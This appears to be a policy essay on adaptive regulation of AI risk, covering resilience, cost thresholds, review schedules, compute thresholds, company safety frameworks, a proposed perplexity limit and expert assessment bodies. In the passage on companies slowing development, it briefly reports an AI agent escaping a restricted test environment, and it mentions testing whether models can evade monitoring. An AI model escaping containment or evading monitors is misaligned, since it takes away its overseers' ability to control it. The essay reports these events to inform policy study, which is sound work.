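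The dispute also became personal because five of the seventeen people behind the 2024 article had undisclosed industry ties. Four had co-founded companies that future AI rules might affect, such as Databricks, Together AI and World Labs. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. Casper and colleagues called the omission a breach of ethical standards and a red flag.

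The complaint about disclosure is fair, but the article also called for more transparency from developers and an early-warning system for dangerous capabilities, which people trying to hide evidence would be unlikely to request.

The gap between the two sides has since narrowed. In July 2025 the same seventeen people and three others recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public, and protect independent researchers from legal action. This time they listed company roles for several members of the group. Both sides now want governments to produce evidence as well as wait for it. They may still disagree about licensing and other limits, because each side's view of those depends partly on how dangerous it expects AI to become.

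### Resilience

Most proposals about advanced AI try to control which systems companies build and who can use them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what a society can do when a dangerous capability spreads anyway. They call this adaptation, and they call a society's capacity to adapt its resilience. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets. The company and the government can intervene at three points:

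1. Avoidance makes the attack harder or less attractive, for example by keeping staff contact details private or punishing offenders.
2. Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed, for example by training staff and limiting how many of them can open sensitive files.
3. Remedy limits the damage after a successful attack, for example by planting false documents among the real ones so that the thief cannot tell which to trust.

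Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on AI systems to become less practical as development gets cheaper and more people can do it. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Controls can also block good uses. A model that refuses to discuss virology is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

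The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience over restrictions on who may have powerful models. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare such restrictions with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Those efforts worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, they say, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government relying on restrictions would have to keep extending its control over what people may build and publish.

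Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of success is computer security. For years, freely available programs have found software flaws far faster than people can. Attackers could use them, but defenders had better access to their own systems and made the programs a standard part of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the early years of internet attacks were painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

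Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect AI to transform society but think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in the technology. They criticise people who rely mainly on slowing AI's progress for safety, though they accept that slowing it can provide valuable time. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Bommasani's support links the dispute over evidence to the case for resilience, because many resilience measures are worth having before anyone has proved how dangerous AI is.

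Screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop someone making a dangerous virus, whether or not they used AI. Suppose screening costs $0.5 billion a year and prevents 10 per cent of a $400 billion loss. It then breaks even when the yearly risk of that loss is 1.25 per cent. If AI creates a yearly risk of 1 per cent, screening would not be worth its cost against AI alone. But if other sources add 0.5 per cent, the total risk is 1.5 per cent and screening is worth having. A lower estimate of the risk from AI would therefore remove only part of the reason for screening.

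Some resilience measures would still fail the test. Better security for every hospital and power grid could cost far more than a reporting rule, and Narayanan and Kapoor give no estimate of the total. Governments also tend to neglect this work. Narayanan and Kapoor blame a political system with too many points at which somebody can block action, and add that burdens on AI companies are easier to justify than burdens on society at large. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, blames incentives. Everyone benefits from preparation, but the costs fall on the few who have to slow down or keep emergency capacity idle, so each company has reason to leave the work to others.

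### If the danger is real

A serious objection is that measures acceptable to everyone may be too weak. In the earlier example, a 5 per cent yearly chance of a $400 billion disaster means an expected loss of $20 billion a year. The reporting rule prevents $0.4 billion of that loss and licensing prevents $5 billion. A government that adopted only the reporting rule, because its benefits exceed its costs under both views, would give up $3 billion a year in net benefit if the pessimists were right. It might also wrongly believe it had dealt with the problem.

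The gap grows if the worst case is much larger. Suppose a pause in development cost $300 billion a year in lost benefits and prevented half the harm. If the disaster would cause $400 billion of damage, the pause would cost more than it saved even if the disaster were certain, because it would save only $200 billion. If the damage would be $400 trillion, roughly three years of the world's output, the pause would break even at a yearly chance of disaster of only 0.15 per cent. If other countries kept developing AI and the pause prevented only 5 per cent of the harm, the break-even chance would be 1.5 per cent. People who disagree about a pause are therefore often disagreeing about how bad the worst case is and whether a pause would work, and a better estimate of p would not settle either question.

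Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such calculations can guide policy. When the loss is enormous, a tiny change in a probability that nobody can measure reverses the answer. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also argues that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable AI would make matters much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies, because its likely harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality. The sensitivity to small changes in probability is a good reason to be wary of any single figure, but the worst case is still possible, and a government that refuses to consider probabilities is still choosing how much risk to accept.

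Supporters of modest measures reply that such measures make stronger ones possible. Fist and Khan want governments to be able to slow the riskiest AI research if it becomes necessary, and say this will be impossible without preparation. An international agreement, for example, would require ways of checking what other countries are doing in their data centres, but by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide are working on that technology. A government can impose strict limits much faster if it already has inspectors, reliable reports and workable methods of checking than if it has to create them in an emergency.

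This reply is persuasive only if the danger gives some warning. If AI systems became dangerous faster than a legislature could pass a law, trained inspectors without legal powers could do little except describe the problem. Resilience also has limits against threats to human survival. Mengesha, who argues for much more preparation, accepts that prevention is still the better investment against such threats, since nobody can recover from extinction.

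An official who thinks the worst case is plausible should therefore treat the modest measures as a minimum. Under the break-even rule, a government has good reason to adopt a costly measure if it is worth its cost under most of the estimates that informed people defend, even if the rest object. If the measure is worth its cost only under the highest estimates, the government can prepare it in detail and get the legal authority now, but bring it into force only if a trigger is met.

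## Writing rules that can tighten and loosen

Since the 1970s, American presidents of both parties have ordered federal agencies to review their old rules, including Jimmy Carter in 1978 and Ronald Reagan in 1981. In 1992 George H. W. Bush gave agencies 90 days to find rules worth scrapping, but a senior Republican adviser later found it hard to name a specific change that resulted. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) collected 32 reported schemes for revisiting federal rules, mostly on health, safety and the environment. Only five qualified as planned adaptation, which requires a commitment to gathering new evidence as well as to reviewing the rule.

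More than half of the 32 schemes either concerned only minor matters such as paperwork or were ones that McCray and colleagues could not confirm anyone had carried out. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some of the remaining schemes changed rules without collecting evidence about their effects. Others collected evidence but did not use it to change rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used one to adjust a rule.

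### The air-quality cycle

The five successful schemes covered air pollution, aircraft safety, prescription drugs, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The air pollution scheme is the most developed. The EPA sets national limits for six common pollutants, and in 1977 Congress required it to review each limit every five years. A review has four steps:

1. Staff in the EPA's research office summarise everything scientists know about how the pollutant affects health.
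2. A committee of outside specialists checks that the summary is sound and up to date.
3. Policy officials consider whether the evidence justifies a different limit.
4. The head of the EPA decides.

Congress also gave the EPA more money than it had requested for research on airborne particles, and the National Academy of Sciences helped plan ten years of research for the coming reviews. The first limit covered all airborne particles. Studies then showed that smaller particles were more strongly linked to illness, so the EPA limited those under 10 micrometres across and later those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that controlling particles accounts for about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation.

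The limits have moved in both directions. In 1979 the EPA raised the limit for ground-level ozone from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million, and in 1997 it adopted a stricter one. But the agency has often missed its five-year deadline for reviews, and McCray and colleagues suggest that a longer interval might be adequate, given the pace of the science. The EPA began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to. Those lawsuits succeeded because Congress had written a deadline into the law. Nobody could have sued in the same way over the 2009 greenhouse gas finding, which had no review date.

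Aviation safety reviews follow incidents rather than a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and also studies near misses. It sends its recommendations to the regulator, and has been independent of the regulator's parent department since 1975. By the time of the survey it had issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all transport, and the authorities had adopted over 80 per cent of them. Reviewing AI rules after each serious incident would suit AI better than a five-year cycle, with a yearly review in case nobody reports an incident.

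### Why agencies avoid reviews

No agency in the survey had pushed for planned adaptation. Congress imposed the air-quality reviews and made the accident investigators independent. Officials gave McCray and colleagues reasonable objections to planned adaptation. It is hard to make a company obey a rule that might soon be softened, and an agency that changes its mind can look weak or open to pressure. Reopening old rules also uses money the agency needs for new ones.

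Companies and campaigners may resist reviews even of rules they dislike. Companies often prefer a poor rule they can plan around to one that keeps changing, and campaigners may fear that companies will outspend them each time a rule reopens. Kenneth Oye said at a 2016 conference that companies expect revisions to make rules stricter, while regulators worry that frequent changes will encourage calls for deregulation (International Risk Governance Council, *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation*, 2016).

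A review can also become a political contest. In 2012 the US government set fuel-economy and emissions limits for cars up to 2025 and promised to review the later ones. Oil prices then fell, which weakened one of the original reasons for the limits. President Obama's EPA finished its review and kept the limits in January 2017, a week before President Trump took office and more than a year before the deadline. Trump's EPA reopened the review and decided in 2018 that the limits were too strict. A review clause should therefore set both an earliest and a latest date, and list the evidence that officials must address.

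If a rule looks permanent, researchers and funders have little reason to study whether it works. McCray and colleagues argue that a known date for reopening the rule gives them a reason, because officials will need the results.

### Five ways to build in change

Lawmakers can choose who has to act for a rule to change, and what happens if nobody does.

| Tool | How it works | Who can block a change | How it fails |
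|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Officials must reconsider the rule by a set date | The agency, by starting late or rushing | The old rule stays, whether too strict or too lax |
| Sunset clause | The rule ends on a set date unless lawmakers renew it | Anyone who can stop a bill | The rule disappears, even if the danger has grown |
| Delegated power | Lawmakers create the duty and let an agency change the details | The agency's leaders, the courts, or lawmakers who keep a veto | The rule follows the wishes of the government in office |
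| Automatic trigger | The rule changes when a measurement passes a set value | Whoever controls the measurement | The rule is too strict or too lax, depending on the error in the measurement |
| If-then commitment | A developer promises certain safeguards if its model gains a certain ability | The developer, by rewriting the promise or not testing for the ability | Safeguards weaken when they become expensive |

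Sunset clauses suit rules that would otherwise be hard to remove. Granger Morgan, another speaker at the 2016 conference, gave the example of safety margins that regulators required for cast metal parts when casting was poorly understood. The margins are still in force even though engineers now understand casting well. But a rule with a sunset clause can expire without anyone showing that it has become unnecessary. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A legislature could put a sunset clause on AI licensing and make incident reporting permanent, so that it would have evidence when deciding whether to renew licensing.

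The default can also favour strictness. Under the Montreal Protocol, the final cut in CFCs would go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop it. Lawmakers should make a rule continue by default if they think wrongly keeping it would be easier to put right than wrongly dropping it, and make it lapse by default if they think the reverse.

Delegating power to an agency is the quickest way to change a rule's details. It let NIH revise its gene-splicing rules about every three months. But a government can also use that power to weaken or tighten a rule without new evidence. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by limiting how far the agency may move a number and requiring it to publish a scientific assessment before moving it either way.

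### The gap between tightening and loosening

The break-even rule leaves out the cost of introducing or removing a measure. In the earlier example, licensing cost $2 billion a year and would prevent $100 billion of loss in a disaster, so it broke even at a yearly chance (p) of 2 per cent. Suppose that setting up the licensing system costs a further $3 billion once, that closing it costs $1.5 billion, and that officials cannot usefully plan more than three years ahead. In billions of dollars:

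- Officials should impose licensing if three years of net benefit exceed the cost of setting it up: 3 × (100p − 2) > 3, so p must be above 3 per cent.
- They should lift it if three years of savings exceed the cost of closing it: 3 × (2 − 100p) > 1.5, so p must be below 1.5 per cent.

Between 1.5 and 3 per cent they should change nothing. This gap is a switching band, like the one in a thermostat. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C, because a boiler that switched at exactly 20°C would start and stop all day.

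Suppose the median expert's estimates in six successive years are 2.4, 1.8, 2.3, 1.7, 2.4 and 1.9 per cent. A government that switched at 2 per cent would impose licensing three times and lift it three times, at a cost of $13.5 billion. Even if every estimate were right, the three years of licensing would produce a net benefit of only $1.1 billion before that cost. A government using the band would never impose licensing, so it would give up the $1.1 billion but avoid the $13.5 billion cost.

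The band also delays action when the danger really changes. If the yearly chance of disaster rises from 1 per cent by half a point a year, it passes 2 per cent after two years and 3 per cent after four. During that two-year delay, the government gives up a net benefit of about $1 billion on average. The average includes a small chance of a very large loss. The chance of disaster over those two years is about 5 per cent without licensing and about 3.75 per cent with it. When the danger falls at the same pace, it takes one year to go from 2 to 1.5 per cent, and licensing costs about $0.25 billion more than it is worth that year.

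Officials can shorten the delay by taking the trend into account. If they expect the chance to keep rising by half a point a year, the next three years of licensing are worth the $3 billion set-up cost once the chance reaches 2.25 per cent. They would then act half a year after the break-even point instead of two years after it. If the chance jumped suddenly from 1 to 5 per cent, the only delay would be the time needed to notice it.

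The width of the band depends on how far ahead officials can plan:

| Planning horizon | Impose above | Lift below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 0.5% |
| 3 years | 3% | 1.5% |
| 10 years | 2.3% | 1.85% |

With a one-year horizon, licensing would start very late and be very hard to remove once in place, even though AI's rapid change might seem to justify so short a horizon. Preparation is a better response to that change than a wider band. If writing the forms and training the inspectors in advance cut the remaining set-up cost from $3 billion to $0.6 billion, officials could impose licensing at 2.6 per cent even with a one-year horizon. Plans for closing the system cheaply would likewise make licensing easier to remove if the danger turned out to be small.

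A band also doesn't protect against a measurement that swings by more than the band's width, as estimates from a small panel could easily do by chance. The law could require two readings in a row above 3 per cent before licensing starts, and two in a row below 1.5 per cent before it ends. That would prevent some false starts, but it would also delay the response to a real change until the second reading.

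### Computing thresholds

AI laws most often use the amount of computing used to train a model to decide which models to regulate, because companies know that amount before release. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European Commission can raise or lower this threshold without a new law, but the European Parliament or the Council of member governments can veto the change. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk, and can later ask the Commission to reconsider.

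California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and gives officials less freedom to change it. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers. Only the legislature can change them. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which is due to take effect in January 2027, creates an office in the state's financial regulator that must publish an annual report. Regular reports make problems visible, but legislators can ignore them.

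SB 53's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations may already be out of date. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than that, including some of the most capable. He also said the threshold had left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic supported 10<sup>26</sup> as a starting point but has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> since June. It believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold would probably affect it more than most of them. That makes the proposal more credible, although rivals do not publish the figures that would confirm Anthropic's greater efficiency.

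A fixed computing threshold grows more lenient as training methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computing to produce a model of a given ability. After two years, a model that once needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold would no longer cover it. A threshold can also become too strict, because as computing gets cheaper, small companies will pass a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations with models that are ordinary by then. A law that covered only models among the most capable at the time would avoid both problems, but regulators would need a reliable way to compare models.

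### The EU's missed deadlines

The EU has also had to revise the dates in its AI Act. The act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards they depend on were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus, that the rules start once it had confirmed that the standards and guidance were available, or by a final date if they were still not available. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

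Parliament approved the changes on 16 June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), about five weeks before the old deadline. Most of the high-risk rules now start in December 2027, but the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, as planned (Mills, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, 2026). The act will take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

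Each option had a drawback. The Commission's version would have tied the start date to the actual obstacle, the missing standards, but companies would not have known when to be ready, and anyone who wanted a delay would have had a reason to hold up the standards. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they can arrive before the standards do, as they did the first time. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the act regulates too much and that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gained time. Someone who thinks the act is too weak could make a similar complaint, since the EU postponed most of the high-risk duties by sixteen months without deciding whether they were the right ones.

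### When companies rewrite their own rules

AI companies' safety frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, which place no burden on a company while its models are far from the thresholds that trigger them. Optimists and pessimists about AI risk can both accept these commitments, since a company that expects its models never to become dangerous also expects never to have to carry them out.

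Several companies changed their promises as their models improved. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its stricter security rules, days before releasing its first model under them, so that they no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to hold back more capable models if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

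The timing looks bad, but it is weak evidence of bad faith. Companies learn most about their tests and safeguards when a threshold is close, so even an honest company would make many of its revisions then. Anthropic's argument about rivals is also reasonable. A promise by one company is unlikely to last if it is burdensome and competitors have not made it. Outsiders can learn more from what accompanied a change than from its timing. If a company relaxes a threshold because new tests show that the danger is smaller than it feared, it should be able to publish the tests.

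SB 53 helps by requiring the largest developers to publish any important change to their frameworks within 30 days, along with a reason. But the state can fine a developer for breaking its framework, so rewriting the framework is safer for a company than breaking it. A legislature could close that loophole by making any loosening apply only to models whose training begins some months after the change. The company could still correct a bad threshold, but loosening a rule would not help a model that was about to fail it. Stricter rules could take effect at once.

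### A shared limit on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, argues that people must deliberately choose how capable such systems become. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

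They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model gives a probability to each piece of text that might come next. If it typically gives the correct piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and if the probability is one in two, its perplexity is 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain level until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. This is an if-then commitment with a number every company could share.

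The proposal is still far from a working rule. Constantin notes that the post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a limit that changes when a written condition is met can still stop a company, but nobody has written the condition yet.

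Choosing the limit would be difficult because progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the testing organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, OpenAI would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the current level. At the new rate, it would take about four months.

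Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that companies should share such figures but thinks perplexity is the wrong basis for a limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it measures only the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers, and this can greatly increase its abilities while its loss stays the same. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used, which compare loss with scores on a broad index of ability:

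| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies would also have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Each company measures loss on its own data, so their numbers are not yet comparable.

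*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) identifies two more problems. First, companies could game the measure. A model that assigned zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could otherwise be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Second, companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. When the limit loosened, they could apply all those methods at once and quickly catch up with where they would have been. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, because it would gain time and other measures could be added later. But the second problem means that a limit should loosen in small steps, with a check on safeguards after each one.

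Kaplan would replace the single number with a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is harder to game, but lawmakers or companies would have to decide how to combine the measures. A faulty measure will tend to make the rule too strict if any one measure can tighten it and all must improve before it loosens, and too lax if all must worsen before it tightens. Some of the measures may also become less reliable, as testers at METR report that abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

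Someone outside the company also has to check the result. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. Anthropic has a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but if a limit depended on such an assessment, readers could not judge whether the company had passed it. Lawmakers could give a government examiner the right to see the full evidence and require the examiner to publish whether the condition had been met.

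Companies have sometimes slowed AI development without a shared rule. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks in November. OpenAI said its pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A limit that also applied to its rivals would reduce that disadvantage, and a rival that doubted the danger would be more likely to accept the limit if it came with a written condition for removing it.

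## Setting up the body that reports what experts think

A law that tightens or loosens with the evidence needs someone to report when the evidence has changed. The regulator that wrote the law is a poor choice, because its staff will be tempted to find that their past decisions were right. An assessment body makes no rules, so it avoids that problem, but only if its designers stop governments, companies and donors from steering it.

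### Separating assessment from decisions

In June 1972 the rear cargo door of a DC-10 airliner blew out over Ontario, and the pilots managed to land. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and recommended changes to the door. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, let the manufacturer make changes informally instead of ordering them. In March 1974 a door failed in the same way on another DC-10, which crashed near Paris and killed all 346 people on board.

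At the time, the investigators and the regulators both belonged to the Department of Transportation. McCray and colleagues write that critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations, and Congress made the board independent in 1975. FAA staff still help with some investigations, but they may not take part in deciding the probable cause.

In all five of the successful schemes that McCray and colleagues found, the people who reassess the evidence are separate from the people who change the rule. This protects findings from bias in both directions, because a regulator has a reason to play down the dangers of a product it has approved and to exaggerate a danger that its budget depends on.

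Separation also makes the assessors easier to ignore. Congress dealt with this by requiring the transportation secretary to answer each of the board's recommendations within 90 days. The secretary may refuse to act but must give reasons.

### A study that both sides paid for

The Health Effects Institute, a research organisation in Boston, has studied air pollution since 1980 with money from both the EPA and the vehicle industry. Each pays about half, and neither controls what the institute publishes.

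In 1997 the EPA set its first limits on the finest airborne particles, relying heavily on two studies. The Harvard Six Cities study had followed about 8,000 adults and found that death rates were 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of about 300,000 adults in 50 cities had found a 17 per cent difference. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised their volunteers confidentiality. Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent check instead.

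The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and gave it the confidential records. The team checked samples of the data against the original documents and found few errors. It then repeated the calculations and got 28 per cent for the Six Cities study and 18 per cent for the Cancer Society study. It also tested whether other differences between the cities, such as income or climate, could explain the deaths. The link with fine particles remained, but in the Cancer Society data it weakened when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. The link was strongest among people who had not finished high school.

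After the team published its results in 2000, EPA officials could rely on the main finding, and industry had a reasonable question to pursue about sulphur dioxide. A congressional committee still subpoenaed the data in 2013, and in January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule giving less weight to studies whose data were not public, which a court struck down within weeks. But complaining that the public cannot see the records is a weaker objection than claiming that the researchers got the answer wrong.

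Tobacco companies also promised honest research, through the committee they set up in 1954, but they were its only funders and their lawyers chose many of the projects. The institute's sponsors have opposing interests, and neither can suppress a result it dislikes. Governments and AI developers could fund a similar institute, but it would be slow. Krewski's team reported about three years after the dispute began, and in that time AI developers would have replaced the model in question several times. Such an institute would be more useful for lasting questions, such as whether laboratory tests of dangerous abilities predict what happens outside the laboratory.

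### The bodies that assess AI now

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report both review existing research for governments. The EU's scientific panel, which has up to 60 experts, advises the European Commission's AI Office and can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model. The table below compares all three with government testing institutes.

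| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel | Government testing institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | UN Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | The chair chooses the writers; governments nominate advisers | European Commission | Government hires staff |
| Who pays | Three governments and a private fund, plus UN staff time | Mainly the British government | EU budget | National budget |
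| Who has the last word on the text | The panel | The chair and writers | The panel, for its alerts | The institute and its ministry |
| What it produces | A yearly report and occasional briefs | A yearly report and shorter updates | Advice and alerts | Test results, some of them public |
| Access to company data | No right to it | No right to it | Can ask the Commission to demand it | Mostly by agreement with companies |

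The testing institutes are the least independent of government, and a minister can change their priorities. But they produce their own evidence, unlike the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report. A planner would want both kinds of body, since a panel can check whether an institute's published tests agree with other research.

### Who appoints the members

A single appointer can decide what an expert body concludes by choosing its members. The US energy secretary did something close to this in 2025 by picking all five people who wrote the report that questioned the dangers of greenhouse gases. To prevent this, an early draft of the UN resolution creating a scientific panel on AI proposed a separate appointment committee of 20, with half chosen by governments and half by the Secretary-General, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Governments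 dropped the committee from the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under it, the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel, and three UN bodies reviewed them, according to António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The General Assembly approved the list of members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). Ukraine, which abstained, was concerned that a Russian nominee might have a conflict of interest, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific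 Panel*. The panel has two American members, but the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, voted against creating it in this form.

The resolution asks for a balance of expertise, region and gender, but not of opinion about how dangerous AI is. In 1962 the US Surgeon General's staff sought balance by considering only scientists who had never taken a public position on smoking. That would fail for AI, because nearly everyone who knows the subject well has said something about its dangers. Choosing people who are known to disagree would work better. Appointers could ask each candidate the standard survey questions about risk and check that the selected members' answers vary about as much as the field's. Candidates might not answer candidly, and the surveys have their own biases, but even a rough check would reveal a panel drawn mainly from one camp.

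All 40 members began three-year terms together, so they could all leave together in 2029. If the panel became much more or less worried between 2028 and 2030, readers could not tell whether the evidence or the membership had changed. Replacing a third of the members each year would make the reports easier to compare.

### Who pays

The UN panel's secretariat has to work within the UN's existing budget, and the General Assembly asked governments, companies and foundations for voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund paid for the first report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the panel named its donors without giving the amounts or conditions. They say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they want donors to pay into a common pool so that no government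 funds a particular output.

Their own disclosures show how hard it is to find anyone with no connection to the subject. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the critique has also received money from the Omidyar Network.

Sponsors of US National Academies reports can neither choose a committee's members nor approve its draft, as McCray and colleagues describe. But sponsors can still decide whether a report gets written. Until 1995 the National Institutes of Health paid the core costs of the Academies' recommendations on vitamins and minerals, which committees reviewed about every five years. Since then the Academies have had to find sponsors for each review, and one on vitamin D and calcium needed nine government agencies as sponsors. An AI panel that depends on separate donations for each brief could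 end up studying whichever dangers or benefits interest its donors.

### Which interests should bar a member

Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they were nominated, and members must keep doing so. But the resolution lists no disqualifying interests and does not require the UN to publish members' disclosures.

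Other bodies do more to manage conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend the most open of these approaches for the UN panel, and rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion. The EU's AI Act already requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of AI providers and to publish their interests.

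In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN panel had links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. Such links are weak evidence that anyone's judgement was affected, because a small number of donors pay for much of the research on AI risk. They would have harmed the panel less if the panel had disclosed them itself.

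Banning company employees altogether, as the tobacco treaty's Article 5.3 guidelines advise for cigarette makers, would exclude some of the people who know most about advanced models. The NTSB has a better arrangement, in which aircraft manufacturers are invited to send engineers to an investigation because they understand the wreckage, but have no part in deciding the cause. AI company staff could submit evidence and comment on an assessment body's drafts without voting on its conclusions. The same should apply to staff of campaigning organisations whose income depends on public alarm. Holding a strong opinion is not a conflict of interest, and treating it as one would leave few qualified members.

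### Whether governments approve the text

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but they do not approve the reports of the UN's scientific panel on AI. They argued about their influence over the panel before creating it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes the design problem as balancing rigour with legitimacy.

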